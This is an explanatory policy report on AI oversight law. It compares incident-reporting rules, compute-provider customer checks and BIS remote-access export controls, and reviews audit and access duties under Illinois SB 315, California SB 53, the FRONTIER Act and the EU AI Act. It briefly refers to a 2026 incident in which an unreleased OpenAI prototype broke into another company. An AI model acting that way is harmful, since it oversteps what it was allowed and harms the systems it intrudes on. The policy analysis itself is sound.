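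These deadlines start at different moments. The NIS2 deadline starts when the company becomes aware of a significant incident, the CIRCIA deadline will start when the company reasonably believes one has occurred, and DORA's shortest deadline starts when the bank classifies the incident as major. The company's lawyers have to record each moment while its engineers are still working out what happened.

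A US government council counted 52 existing or proposed federal reporting requirements in 2023, according to Bright Defense's *CISA Advances CIRCIA Reporting Rule Toward 2026 Deadline*. CIRCIA would remove some of the duplication by exempting a company from reporting to CISA if it had already reported to another federal agency that has an information-sharing agreement with CISA. This would help defence contractors in particular, but only if the agencies sign the agreements.

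Illinois similarly lets its agency designate a federal standard that is at least substantially equivalent to the state's, and AI developers that follow the federal standard are treated as complying with the state's. The federal standard does not have to require reports to Illinois, so this arrangement could reduce paperwork but leave the state unaware of incidents.

The EU already has a single platform for reports under one law, the Cyber Resilience Act. Since 11 September 2026, makers of connected products and software have had to use it to report severe incidents and actively exploited weaknesses, again with deadlines of 24 and 72 hours. One submission reaches both the national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. The Act generally doesn't cover standalone cloud services, and its reports are required in addition to those under other laws, according to Penningtons Manches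 Cooper's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

The Digital Omnibus proposed a wider version, also run by ENISA, for reports under NIS2, DORA, the GDPR and two other laws. A company would submit its information once, and the system would pass it to the right authorities. The proposal would also require companies to report a personal data breach only if it was likely to put people at high risk, and would give them 96 hours instead of 72 to do so.

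A shared entry point would save the most work if the laws behind it also used the same definition of a reportable incident and started the deadline at the same time. Otherwise a company still has to check each law to see whether it must report. A single store of reports about unrepaired weaknesses would also be an attractive target for attackers. The proposal left out the AI Act, so a developer in OpenAI's position would still report its model's behaviour separately to the AI Office, while the company the model had broken into would use the shared system.

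## What must compute providers report about their customers and machines?

A compute provider could tell a government about a very large AI model while a customer is still training it, long before any incident. As of December 2026, neither the United States nor the EU seems to require this. The US government planned to require such reports about foreign customers in 2023 but dropped the plan in 2025. The duties now in force have other purposes. US export rules require data centres abroad to find out whether Chinese companies own their customers, and EU data centres must report their energy and water use.

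### The provider as a checkpoint

Governments already have airlines verify passengers' identities and refuse to board some of them, and have banks identify their clients and report suspicious payments. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government give compute providers a similar job. A provider would verify the identity of anyone renting more than a set amount of computing power, keep records, look for fraud and report customers who matched a high-risk profile. The government could then tell the provider to refuse those customers. Microsoft, a large provider, had already suggested something similar.

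Heim and colleagues expanded this into four roles: protecting the models on the provider's machines, keeping records, verifying what customers claim, and enforcing rules by limiting access. For example, if a law required developers to get a licence before training a model above a certain size, a provider that saw a customer approaching that size could ask for the licence. If the customer had none, the provider could alert the regulator and stop the job.

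The main benefit of reporting by compute providers is that it gives a second source of evidence to regulators, who otherwise depend largely on what AI companies report about themselves. Few providers can host the largest training runs, so regulators would have few companies to supervise. But some leading developers own their data centres, and others have close partnerships with their compute providers. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to a company's internal use of its own compute. This would close a loophole, but a company's report on its own training run is not independent evidence.

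### What a provider can see

| Record | What a provider can infer | What it cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and payment details | Who opened the account and who pays | Who really benefits, if the customer is a reseller or a shell company |
| Processor hours | The most computing the customer could have done | How efficiently the customer used the chips |
| Power use | Whether the chips ran steadily for weeks, as in training, or followed daily demand | What they were calculating |
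| Network traffic | Whether thousands of chips were working on one job | What data they exchanged |

None of these records covers a model's training data or safety tests. Heim and colleagues hope that customers will eventually be able to prove facts about both, without revealing anything else about them, through "confidential computing", which uses the same kind of secure enclave as the double-blind tests described earlier. The records would not help the hospital either, because the triage assistant's queries would look like any other use of a finished model.

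### How large is 10^26 operations?

The 2023 US order on AI used a threshold of 10^26 operations, and state laws now use the same figure to decide which developers they cover. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second at best in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Real training runs achieve perhaps 40% of that, or 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. At that rate, the threshold is:

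10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds ≈ 69 million chip-hours

A customer with 100,000 chips would reach it in about 29 days. If each chip cost $2 an hour to rent, the bill would be about $139 million, so the provider would be unlikely to overlook the customer.

Egan and Heim chose total operations as the measure because providers bill by the chip-hour and can convert chip-hours into operations. The conversion is rough, though. A provider that assumed every chip ran at its maximum rate would report a customer after 28 million chip-hours, while one that assumed 20% efficiency would wait until 139 million. A reporting rule would have to set the conversion for each type of chip, or two providers with identical customers could reach different conclusions about whether to report them.

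A customer could also stay below the threshold by changing providers. Suppose it rents 100,000 chips from each of five firms in turn, for about six days each, and takes the partly trained model with it. Each firm records 14 million chip-hours, or 2 × 10^25 operations, which is a fifth of the threshold. No firm has to report anything, even though the finished model has used 10^26 operations. Using all five firms at once would be harder. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that training a large system required chips in the same place, but renting from one firm at a time avoids that problem. The customer would still have to find five firms with 100,000 chips free for a week, so this would work better against a lower threshold.

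Egan and Heim wanted providers to work with one another and with the government to prevent evasion. They also asked for official guidance on competition law, which may limit what rival providers can tell each other about customers. It would probably be simpler for each provider to report customers above 10^25 operations to one agency, which could add up the totals. All five firms in the example would then have to report.

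### The American plan that lapsed

On 19 January 2021, at the end of his first term, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make US cloud providers verify the identities of their foreign customers. The order targeted hackers who rent American servers to hide the origin of their attacks. Providers would record details such as customers' names, addresses, means of payment and the IP addresses they logged in from. More than two years later, Egan and Heim found that US providers still had no duty to verify who was using their advanced chips.

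President Biden's October 2023 order told the Commerce Department to require reports from cloud providers when foreign customers trained highly capable AI models. It also required any company with a very large computing cluster to disclose the cluster's location and computing power. This applied to clusters with a maximum capacity above 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100 chips. In January 2024 the department proposed a rule to carry out both customer identity checks and the reporting of foreign training runs.

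The proposed rule left out domestic customers, although an American company can also train a dangerous model. Heim and colleagues recommended that the rule cover them too. Later in 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have made operators of large clusters identify all customers who bought enough computing power to train the most capable models, but the governor vetoed it.

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, ending the plan for reports on training runs and clusters. The revocation did not affect Trump's own 2021 order, but no final rule on customers' identities seems to have followed.

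### Export controls follow the chip

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to Chinese companies since October 2022. But the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, had advised that renting out computing power was not an export, since the provider ships nothing to the user. Chinese companies could therefore rent access to chips in Malaysia that they could not buy. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon became leading importers of advanced chips, partly because data centres there sold computing power to China.

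BIS closed much of this gap on 19 November 2026. Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that gives covered companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chips' combined speed. Covered companies are those based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The threshold equals the maximum computing power of about 750 H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

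This is a limit on capacity, so it applies however briefly the customer uses the chips. At the rate assumed earlier, 750 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. The rule therefore affects many companies that could not train a frontier model on the chips they rent. That seems deliberate, because the aims of BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) include preventing both the training and the running of advanced models.

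A data centre in Japan that bought its chips lawfully would need a licence to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese company's subsidiary. The chips would not move, but BIS would treat the change of use as a transfer. The operator would need the licence even if someone else had imported the chips. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence, until 17 February 2027.

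BIS gets information about data centres' customers through the exporters that supply the data centres, rather than asking the data centres for customer lists. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS expects exporters to obtain and keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including who directly or indirectly owns them. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a forbidden use unless the exporter resolves the doubt before shipping. This gives data centres outside the United States a reason to share the information, since one that keeps its customers secret may be unable to buy more chips. The hospital cannot put similar pressure on the companies that supply its vendor.

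Exporters must report directly to BIS in some cases. The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, but exempts chips for American-owned companies if the supplier files monthly reports. Each report lists the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its processing performance, the quantity and the date. BIS can use these reports to track where chips go, but not what anyone computes with them. Another exemption covers systems that only recommend products or content, such as those used by online shops, and suppliers who rely on it must also notify BIS.

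The threshold applies to the combined total across "linked data centers." Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as sites networked to share resources and balance work as one. An operator therefore can't stay below the threshold by dividing a customer's chips among its own connected buildings. But two unconnected firms that each rented 700 H100s to the same Chinese company would apparently both stay below it, as the five providers did in the earlier example.

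### Can BIS regulate access without a new law?

WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had supported a new law on this subject, apparently because it thought it needed one. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate remote use of controlled chips as well as their export. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), but the Senate had not passed it by mid-November. WilmerHale concludes that it is unclear whether BIS has the authority to impose every part of the new rule.

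BIS also maintains that an earlier rule already required a licence for some of these arrangements, for example when a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing power. It wants companies that broke that rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past arrangements contestable, and they fit poorly with BIS's earlier advice that renting out computing power was not an export. Nvidia seems to have adopted the same limit. It has indicated it would not sell to customers who rent more than half of their chips to Chinese companies, according to a CNBC report cited in ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*.

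Congress may soon give BIS firmer authority. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that by early December congressional leaders had agreed to add the AI Overwatch Act, which has its own provisions on remote access, to the annual defence bill. They also agreed to add the Chip Security Act, which would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of tracking the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad. The defence bill had not yet passed.

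Nvidia and other companies had argued that tracking chips was untested and might not be feasible. Nvidia now says it will require firms outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can locate processors for government audits. This weakens the argument that tracking might not be feasible. Tracking could reveal that someone had smuggled a chip from Singapore to China, but it could not show whether a chip still in Singapore was being used by someone in Shanghai. Inspectors would still need the data centre's customer records to find that out.

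The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act, proposed on 3 June 2026, responds to a shortage of computing capacity and dependence on foreign providers, according to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026). The Parliament's two lead negotiators want accredited auditors to check whether a cloud service qualifies as "sovereign", according to Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026). These audits would show public buyers how far a provider depends on foreign companies, but would not identify which of its customers are training large models. The EU aims to adopt the law in late 2027.

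### What European data centres already report

Governments can collect regular reports about the machines themselves, as the EU does under its energy rules. Operators must report by 15 May each year on any EU data centre whose computing equipment can draw at least 500 kilowatts, enough for roughly 400 H100 chips and their servers. Each report covers the previous calendar year.

EUDCA's *Energy Efficiency Directive*, from the industry's European association, lists 31 items in each report:

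- 7 facts about the site and its operation, such as its location and type
- 18 energy and sustainability indicators, including electricity use, water use and reused heat
- 2 measures of the capacity of its servers and storage
- 4 measures of data traffic

The rules specify how to measure the indicators, and operators must keep a record of their measuring points and devices for at least ten years, so an auditor could check where a number came from. A report on a training run would need equally precise rules, such as a fixed conversion from chip-hours to operations.

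The reports cannot replace such a scheme. Training a model with 10^26 operations on H100s would use around 90 gigawatt-hours of electricity, but a site's yearly total does not identify its customers or show whether the electricity went to one training run or millions of ordinary queries.

The EU initially planned to keep each site's report confidential and publish only combined figures. Under a regulation that the European Commission adopted in September 2026, its database will also issue a public label for each site by 15 August 2027, unless the Parliament or the Council objects. The labels grade sites from A to G, according to National Law Review's *European Commission Advances Data Center Sustainability Ratings* (2026). One grade is for power usage effectiveness, a site's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. A score of 1.15 or less earns an A, and a score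 above 1.9 earns a G. The Commission is now consulting on minimum standards, which may limit what operators can build.

Data centre operators raised some of the objections that AI companies might raise to reports on training runs. In January 2024 the trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2024) warned of duplicate reporting and recommended that authorities erase the data to prevent leaks of confidential business information. A report criticised Ireland, which has an unusually large number of data centres for its size, for struggling to set up the systems needed to collect the information, according to the Irish Examiner's *Report criticises Ireland's 'struggle to implement necessary systems'*. A government that struggles to collect yearly energy figures may not be ready to act on news of a training run that lasts 29 days.

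### Privacy, cost and ways around the rules

Providers would have to monitor all their customers to find the few they must report, which sounds like mass surveillance. Heim and colleagues reply that providers already meter every customer for billing, and that only a handful of large companies would be reported. European privacy law also protects individuals much more than companies. This is a good answer if providers report only a customer's name and total use of computing power. It is less convincing if they must also verify what customers do, because many providers sell their own AI models and would be examining a rival's work. The reports would also be sensitive, since they could reveal when a company's next model was due.

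The cost depends mostly on the threshold. Checking the identity of a customer that spends $139 million on one training run would add almost nothing to the bill. The BIS rule will cost more because it covers far smaller customers and requires checks further down the supply chain. WilmerHale notes that a data centre may have an acceptable customer that is training a model for a Chinese company. An identity check alone would not reveal this. The Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) adds that customers often share machines and that their work may move between connected sites.

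Customers might also leave for countries with fewer reporting requirements. The growth of data centres in Southeast Asia after the first export controls suggests that they will, at least when they have no lawful way to buy chips at home. Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on Chinese access to American clouds partly for this reason. They thought a ban would reduce US companies' market share and encourage China to rely on its own technology. They also preferred renting out computing power to selling chips, because a provider can cut off a customer at any time but nobody can recall an exported chip.

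The BIS rule applies to American chips around the world, so a Chinese company gains little by moving from a data centre in Malaysia to one in Mexico. The company could still avoid the rule by using Chinese chips. Covering those chips would require an international agreement, which Heim and colleagues consider essential but do not work out in detail.

Better training methods could weaken any threshold based on computing power. Suppose they halve the computing needed for a given ability every year. A developer that needs 10^26 operations today would need 2.5 × 10^25 in two years, or 17 million chip-hours, and its provider would no longer have to report it. A fixed threshold would still cover the leading developers as long as they kept using more computing power, but it would miss those who later reproduced the same abilities with less.

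Egan and Heim propose that the government regularly reassess the threshold with the industry. Lowering it would bring those developers back into the scheme, along with many harmless customers who use as much computing power. An agency could adjust the threshold more quickly than a legislature, but without providers' usage records it would have to guess how many customers each new level would cover.

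## What must AI developers open to auditors and regulators by law?

From January 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year and give the auditor access to internal records. California and New York require developers to publish documents about their safety practices, and a bill in Congress would require yearly audits nationwide. In the EU, a regulator can demand a developer's documents and run its own tests on the developer's models. The American laws mainly concern catastrophes, so only the EU law is of much use to the hospital with the triage assistant.

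### Illinois's yearly audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the act's audit duty as a significant step beyond the California and New York laws. The enacted text from the Illinois General Assembly has the same audit and reporting rules as the engrossed bill, the earlier version that supplied the definition of a critical safety incident.

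The audit duty applies to "large frontier developers", meaning those that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. It does not cover a compute provider that only rents out machines, or a company like the triage vendor.

The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the requirements to have a safety framework and to have it audited start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, and an auditor hired in early 2028 would find little to check at first because the framework would only just have become compulsory. The first public report may therefore not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

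A framework describes how a developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. It must cover ten topics, including the security of unreleased model weights and the risks from the developer's internal use of its models. The developer must publish and follow the framework, but it sets its own thresholds for deciding when a model is dangerous. A developer could therefore follow lax thresholds and still pass the audit.

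The auditor also checks whether the developer meets its other duties under the same section of the Act. These include publishing, with each new model, a report that summarises its risk assessments and how far outside evaluators took part, and not making materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

### What the auditor can see in Illinois

The developer must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the Act. This outside-the-box access could cover test results, release approvals and the minutes of safety meetings.

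However, the clause mentions only materials and does not expressly entitle the auditor to interview staff or put questions to a model. An auditor could argue that the Act requires a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether senior staff have the authority to carry out the framework, which is hardly possible without talking to them. The argument is good, but the Act does not provide a way to settle such disputes outside court. An auditor who loses the argument can still describe in the report what information it reviewed, as the Act requires.

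For security, the developer may restrict note taking, stop the auditor from copying or removing materials, and require all reading to take place on the developer's premises. These limits make sense for model weights or instructions for making a weapon. Applying them to everything would be hard to reconcile with another clause that requires audits to follow generally accepted auditing standards. Auditors normally keep working papers so that someone else can check how they reached their conclusions, and an auditor who leaves without notes cannot later show that it did the work.

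A developer and its auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, so an investor in a developer cannot audit it. The developer may pay the auditor but cannot make payment depend on the result. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier AI safety, and its report must name the people involved and disclose their conflicts of interest.

But the developer chooses the auditor and can choose a different one the next year, so an auditor that wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues wanted terms against shopping around for auditors to prevent this problem. The Act does not require auditors to have a licence, and it does not expressly stop them from selling the developer other services.

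### What the state does not see

Suppose a developer promises in its framework not to release any new model until it has tested whether the model can help with biological weapons. The auditor finds that the developer released one model while the test was still running. The auditor reports this as a material deviation, names the test, gives the partial results and explains why managers went ahead.

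The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. It may redact what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. It sends the same redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. If either office asks to see the report, the Act again lets the developer provide a redacted version. Officials might learn, for example, that the developer released a model before finishing a test, but not which test or what the partial results showed.

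The developer's hired auditor can read the whole report, but the officials who enforce the law see only a redacted copy and must judge from it whether the missing parts matter. The developer must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as its security concerns allow, but no official checks the justification against the hidden text.

The next year's auditor could check the redactions, because the rules on them are in the section it audits. If it found that the developer had hidden something without good reason, the developer would struggle to justify redacting that finding too. But the check would come a year late, and the developer would have chosen that auditor as well.

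The state could also get the full report through a lawsuit. The attorney general can sue a developer that fails to publish a compliant document, and could ask the court to order the developer to produce the unredacted copy. The developer must keep that copy for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards, so it should still exist. To justify a suit, though, the attorney general would need some reason to suspect the redactions. A whistleblower could provide one, since the Act protects safety staff who report violations to the state.

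Under the Act, unredacted audit reports "in the possession of" the agency or attorney general are exempt from public records requests, as are the auditor's notes and working papers. The Act never requires a developer to send either office an unredacted report, but the exemption would matter if they obtained one through a lawsuit or a leak.

Illinois could receive full audit reports in the same way it receives other sensitive documents, although keeping the reports from the state does leave fewer places from which someone could steal them. A large developer must send the state agency a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets. The state must limit access to staff who need to know and protect the summaries from intruders, and the summaries are exempt from public records requests.

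The quarterly summaries may prove more useful than the audit for problems like the July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI was testing an unreleased prototype. The state could learn from them about a risky internal system before its release. However, the developer writes the summaries and only has to summarise the assessments it has made.

### California and New York rely on documents

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. They must publish a report with each new model and send the state summaries of risks from internal use. Illinois's law takes much of its wording from SB 53. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) notes that New York's RAISE Act similarly requires safety disclosures.

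SB 53 does not require an audit. A developer must describe how it uses outside assessors and disclose how much they were involved in testing a new model. A developer that involved none could comply by saying so. Outsiders can compare the company's published framework and reports with each other, but they cannot check either against its internal records.

California has considered going further. The bill its governor vetoed in 2024 would have required yearly independent audits of developers from 2026. A draft of SB 53 included audits from 2030, but lawmakers removed them before it passed. AB 1405, introduced in 2025, proposed a system for AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and for the public to report auditors' misconduct. Illinois has no such system, so developers there have no official list of qualified auditors to consult, and customers have no obvious place to complain about a bad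 one.

Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three state laws similar enough to form a de facto national standard, because developers offer the same models across the country. That is probably true of the frameworks and reports, and likely of the audit too, since a developer would gain little by leaving its California offices out of an audit that Illinois requires. Anthropic and OpenAI took part in negotiating the Illinois law, according to Broadband Breakfast, which makes it more likely that they can comply without much difficulty and may also explain why the developer has so much control over the report.

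### The FRONTIER Act's two kinds of check

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and group developers by size if they have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations.

| | Large developer | Very large developer |
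|---|---|---|
| Revenue over the past 36 months | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
| Spending on AI development over the same period | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Outside check | Yearly compliance audit | The same audit, plus continuing assessment by a licensed organisation |

These thresholds would cover some companies that Illinois does not cover. A start-up that earned $60 million over three years and spent $2 billion on AI would need a federal audit, even though its revenue is far below the Illinois minimum.

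Most of the bill's audit clause matches the Illinois text almost word for word, including the payment rules and the limits on note taking, but the bill would give the auditor more access. The developer would have to give the auditor access to "materials, records, personnel, systems" and other information reasonably necessary for the audit, so the auditor could clearly interview a safety engineer or examine a running system.

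The federal auditor would have a narrower task in one respect, because it would check only whether the developer followed its own framework. But the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so developers would have less freedom to write lenient ones.

For very large developers, the bill adds "independent verification organizations" (IVOs), which would judge whether the framework and the company's safeguards are good enough. To be licensed, an IVO would have to show the Commerce Department that it is independent of the AI industry and that its methods are adequate. The developer would still choose and hire its own IVO, but only a licensed one.

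The IVO would report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften the findings before officials read them. The developer would then have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems, and the IVO would have seven days to judge whether the developer's plan is adequate.

If the IVO concluded from new information that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, it would have to say so within seven days. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development or use.

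### What would count as safe enough?

An IVO would assess whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines these as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. In its simplest form, the test is:

expected benefits > probability of catastrophe × damage

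Suppose a model would bring $100 billion in benefits and has a 5% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is 0.05 × $1 trillion = $50 billion, half the expected benefit, so on this reading the developer could pass. An IVO could give catastrophes extra weight, but the definition does not require it to. The probability would also be largely guesswork, and raising it from 5% to 15% would reverse the result.

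Fathom (2026), the American non-profit that developed and promotes the IVO model, argues that Congress should not fix a single testing method in law. It favours competing verifiers that improve their methods and lose their licences if their work fails in practice. This is a sensible way to keep testing up to date as models change, but a less convincing guard against leniency. Catastrophes are rare, so an IVO that approved weak safeguards could attract clients for years before anything went wrong. The Under Secretary could order another assessment to check an IVO's findings, which would probably expose a lenient IVO sooner than a disaster would.

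The bill would also protect licensed IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes involving the models they assessed, unless a victim could prove by clear and convincing evidence that wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Organisations might be reluctant to take the work without some protection, but this much would leave a careless IVO with little risk of liability to victims and answerable mainly to the Commerce Department.

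### Would the Commerce Department get the full audit report?

The bill is unclear about who would see the yearly compliance audit in full. Section 4(c) requires the developer to send the Under Secretary and the US Attorney General "a copy of the redacted report" and gives them access to the report on request, again with redactions. But under Section 4(f), a developer that redacts anything it publishes under Section 4 must send the Under Secretary "an unredacted copy".

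The audit report is one of those publications, and Section 4(c) refers to Section 4(f) for the rules on redacting it. The better reading is therefore that the Under Secretary would get both versions, while the Attorney General would get only the redacted one.

The specific clause on audits and the general one on redactions do not contradict each other, since a company can send one redacted copy and one full copy. A developer could still make a serious argument that the specific clause should prevail. It could also point to Section 5, which expressly gives both officials access to IVOs' unredacted reports, and argue that Congress could have used the same words for compliance audits if it had wanted the same access.

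The confusion probably comes from copying the Illinois text. Section 4(c) closely follows the Illinois clause on redacted reports, but the Illinois rules on redactions do not require the developer to send anyone the unredacted report. The federal drafters seem to have added that requirement without changing the clause on audits.

The answer would matter most for developers in the lower tier, because the compliance audit would be the only compulsory outside check on them. The government would see full IVO reports on the very large companies either way. Congress could settle the question by adding one sentence to Section 4(c).

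The bill would let state attorneys general opt in to receive IVO reports, but one clause appears to give them the full reports and another the redacted ones. The bill also exempts IVO reports from the Freedom of Information Act but does not expressly exempt full compliance audits. If the Commerce Department held such an audit, it would probably have to rely on the ordinary exemption for trade secrets to withhold it.

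### Federal law in place of state law

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, third-party audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets. The ban on enforcement and the sponsors' stated aim both suggest that the bill covers existing laws, though a state could argue that obligations already in its laws are not "new". If the bill passed, Illinois could lose its audit law before the first report appeared.

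States would keep control over their own purchases of AI, so a state hospital could still demand audit rights from the triage vendor even if the state could not require an audit of the developer.

The Great American AI Act, an earlier draft from June 2026, would have blocked a wider range of state laws for three years. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI judged it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thought its treatment of state laws made it harmful overall (Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*). The FRONTIER Act's ban on state laws covers fewer subjects but has no end date.

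On 19 November, Trahan outlined a revised version of the bill that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). It would also let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards. Fathom had asked for a similar power because the bill as introduced gives the government few ways to act before a catastrophe is imminent. The full text of the revised version had not appeared by the end of November.

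The more protective law would not always be easy to identify, because Illinois requires audits of more of a developer's duties, while the federal bill gives auditors more access. Illinois partly addresses this by accepting a federal standard in place of its own rules only if that standard requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A company therefore could not avoid an audit by following the federal standard instead.

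In September, the bill was still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If Congress does not pass it before the new session begins on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats won control of both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), so a later version may leave the states more room to regulate. Representative Ted Lieu, who will join the House Democratic leadership in January, is drafting his own bill on testing, audits and disclosure. He has said he would reject a law that stops states from setting higher standards (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*).

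### In the EU, the regulator looks for itself

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document how they built and tested their models, and the European Commission can check compliance through its AI Office. The Act does not require them to hire a yearly auditor. Their strictest duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

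The Commission's powers increase in three steps:

- **Article 91: documents.** The Commission can request the documentation that the Act requires, and any further information it needs to assess compliance. A scientific panel of independent experts can ask it to make such a request.
- **Article 92: evaluations.** The AI Office can test a model if the documents are insufficient, or if it needs to investigate systemic risks. It can appoint independent experts to do the work. The Commission can request access through the model's interface or other technical means, including source code.
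- **Article 93: corrective measures.** The Commission can ask a developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has found, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

Before using any of these powers, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. The developer could use this to explain its tests and offer less intrusive access, but also to delay.

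The Illinois auditor depends on a client for its fee, while the AI Office chooses its own experts and can pursue whatever they find. But the AI Office does not have to evaluate any model, so a developer that attracts no suspicion might never be evaluated. Articles 91 and 92 also give it no express right to enter a developer's offices, whereas DORA gives an overseer of cloud providers the right to enter theirs. The AI Office has strong powers to test a model but weaker means of finding a document that a developer has not mentioned.

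The Commission has been able to enforce these rules only since 2 August 2026. It will often need to request and study documents before it can justify an evaluation, so the power to demand source code may go unused for some time. That power could still affect how developers answer requests for documents, because an incomplete answer gives the AI Office a reason to evaluate the model.

### A route to the model behind a product

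Article 74 deals with high-risk AI systems, which include those for triaging emergency patients. Once the high-risk rules apply, a national authority investigating a triage assistant will have full access to the provider's documentation and the data used to train and test the system. It can demand source code only if it needs the code to assess compliance and has found other checks insufficient.

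The provider in this case is the triage vendor, which does not have the underlying model's training records. Under Article 75, if the national authority cannot finish its investigation because it lacks information about the general-purpose model, it can ask the AI Office for help. The AI Office must supply relevant information within 30 days and can use its own powers to obtain it from the developer.

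This is the only arrangement described so far that would let a regulator follow the diabetic patient's case from the hospital, through the vendor, to the developer without relying on a chain of contracts. But the AI Office decides what information is relevant, and the investigation concerns compliance with the Act rather than the hospital's questions. Confidentiality rules could also stop the authority from showing the hospital what it learned.

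### Outside evaluators under the code of practice

Developers can use the EU's code of practice to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. The code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025. Developers that do not sign must show compliance in another way.

Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators, as well as their own staff, test models with systemic risk. A signatory can skip the outside evaluation only if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the signatory searches early and cannot find a qualified evaluator. The second exception is understandable while evaluators are scarce, but a signatory could use it to avoid outside testing by setting terms that no evaluator would accept. The AI Office would need to ask which evaluators the signatory approached and what access it offered.

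The developer chooses these evaluators, and the code requires only that they get adequate access, rather than a fixed level like those Charnock and colleagues proposed. After release, signatories must also give some outside evaluators free access to the model, including versions with fewer safeguards. Signatories must not retaliate against these evaluators for publishing findings if the evaluators follow the rules.

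The AI Office sees more of the results than Illinois officials would. Signatories give it their frameworks and a detailed report on each model, redacted only where national security law requires it. The model report includes any available reports from outside evaluators. The public gets only summaries, and only where publication helps to assess or reduce systemic risks. The Office can therefore compare what a company told it with what the company told the public.

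### The regimes compared

| Regime | Who chooses the outsider | What the developer must open | Who can read the full findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Developer, if it uses one | Published frameworks and model reports; summaries of internal risks for the state | Developer and any evaluator it hires |
| RAISE Act (New York), from 2027 | Developer, if it uses one | Safety disclosures | Developer and any evaluator it hires |
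| SB 315 audit (Illinois), from 2028 | Developer | All materials reasonably necessary | Developer and auditor |
| FRONTIER Act compliance audit (US bill) | Developer | Materials, records, staff and systems | Developer, auditor and probably the Commerce Department |
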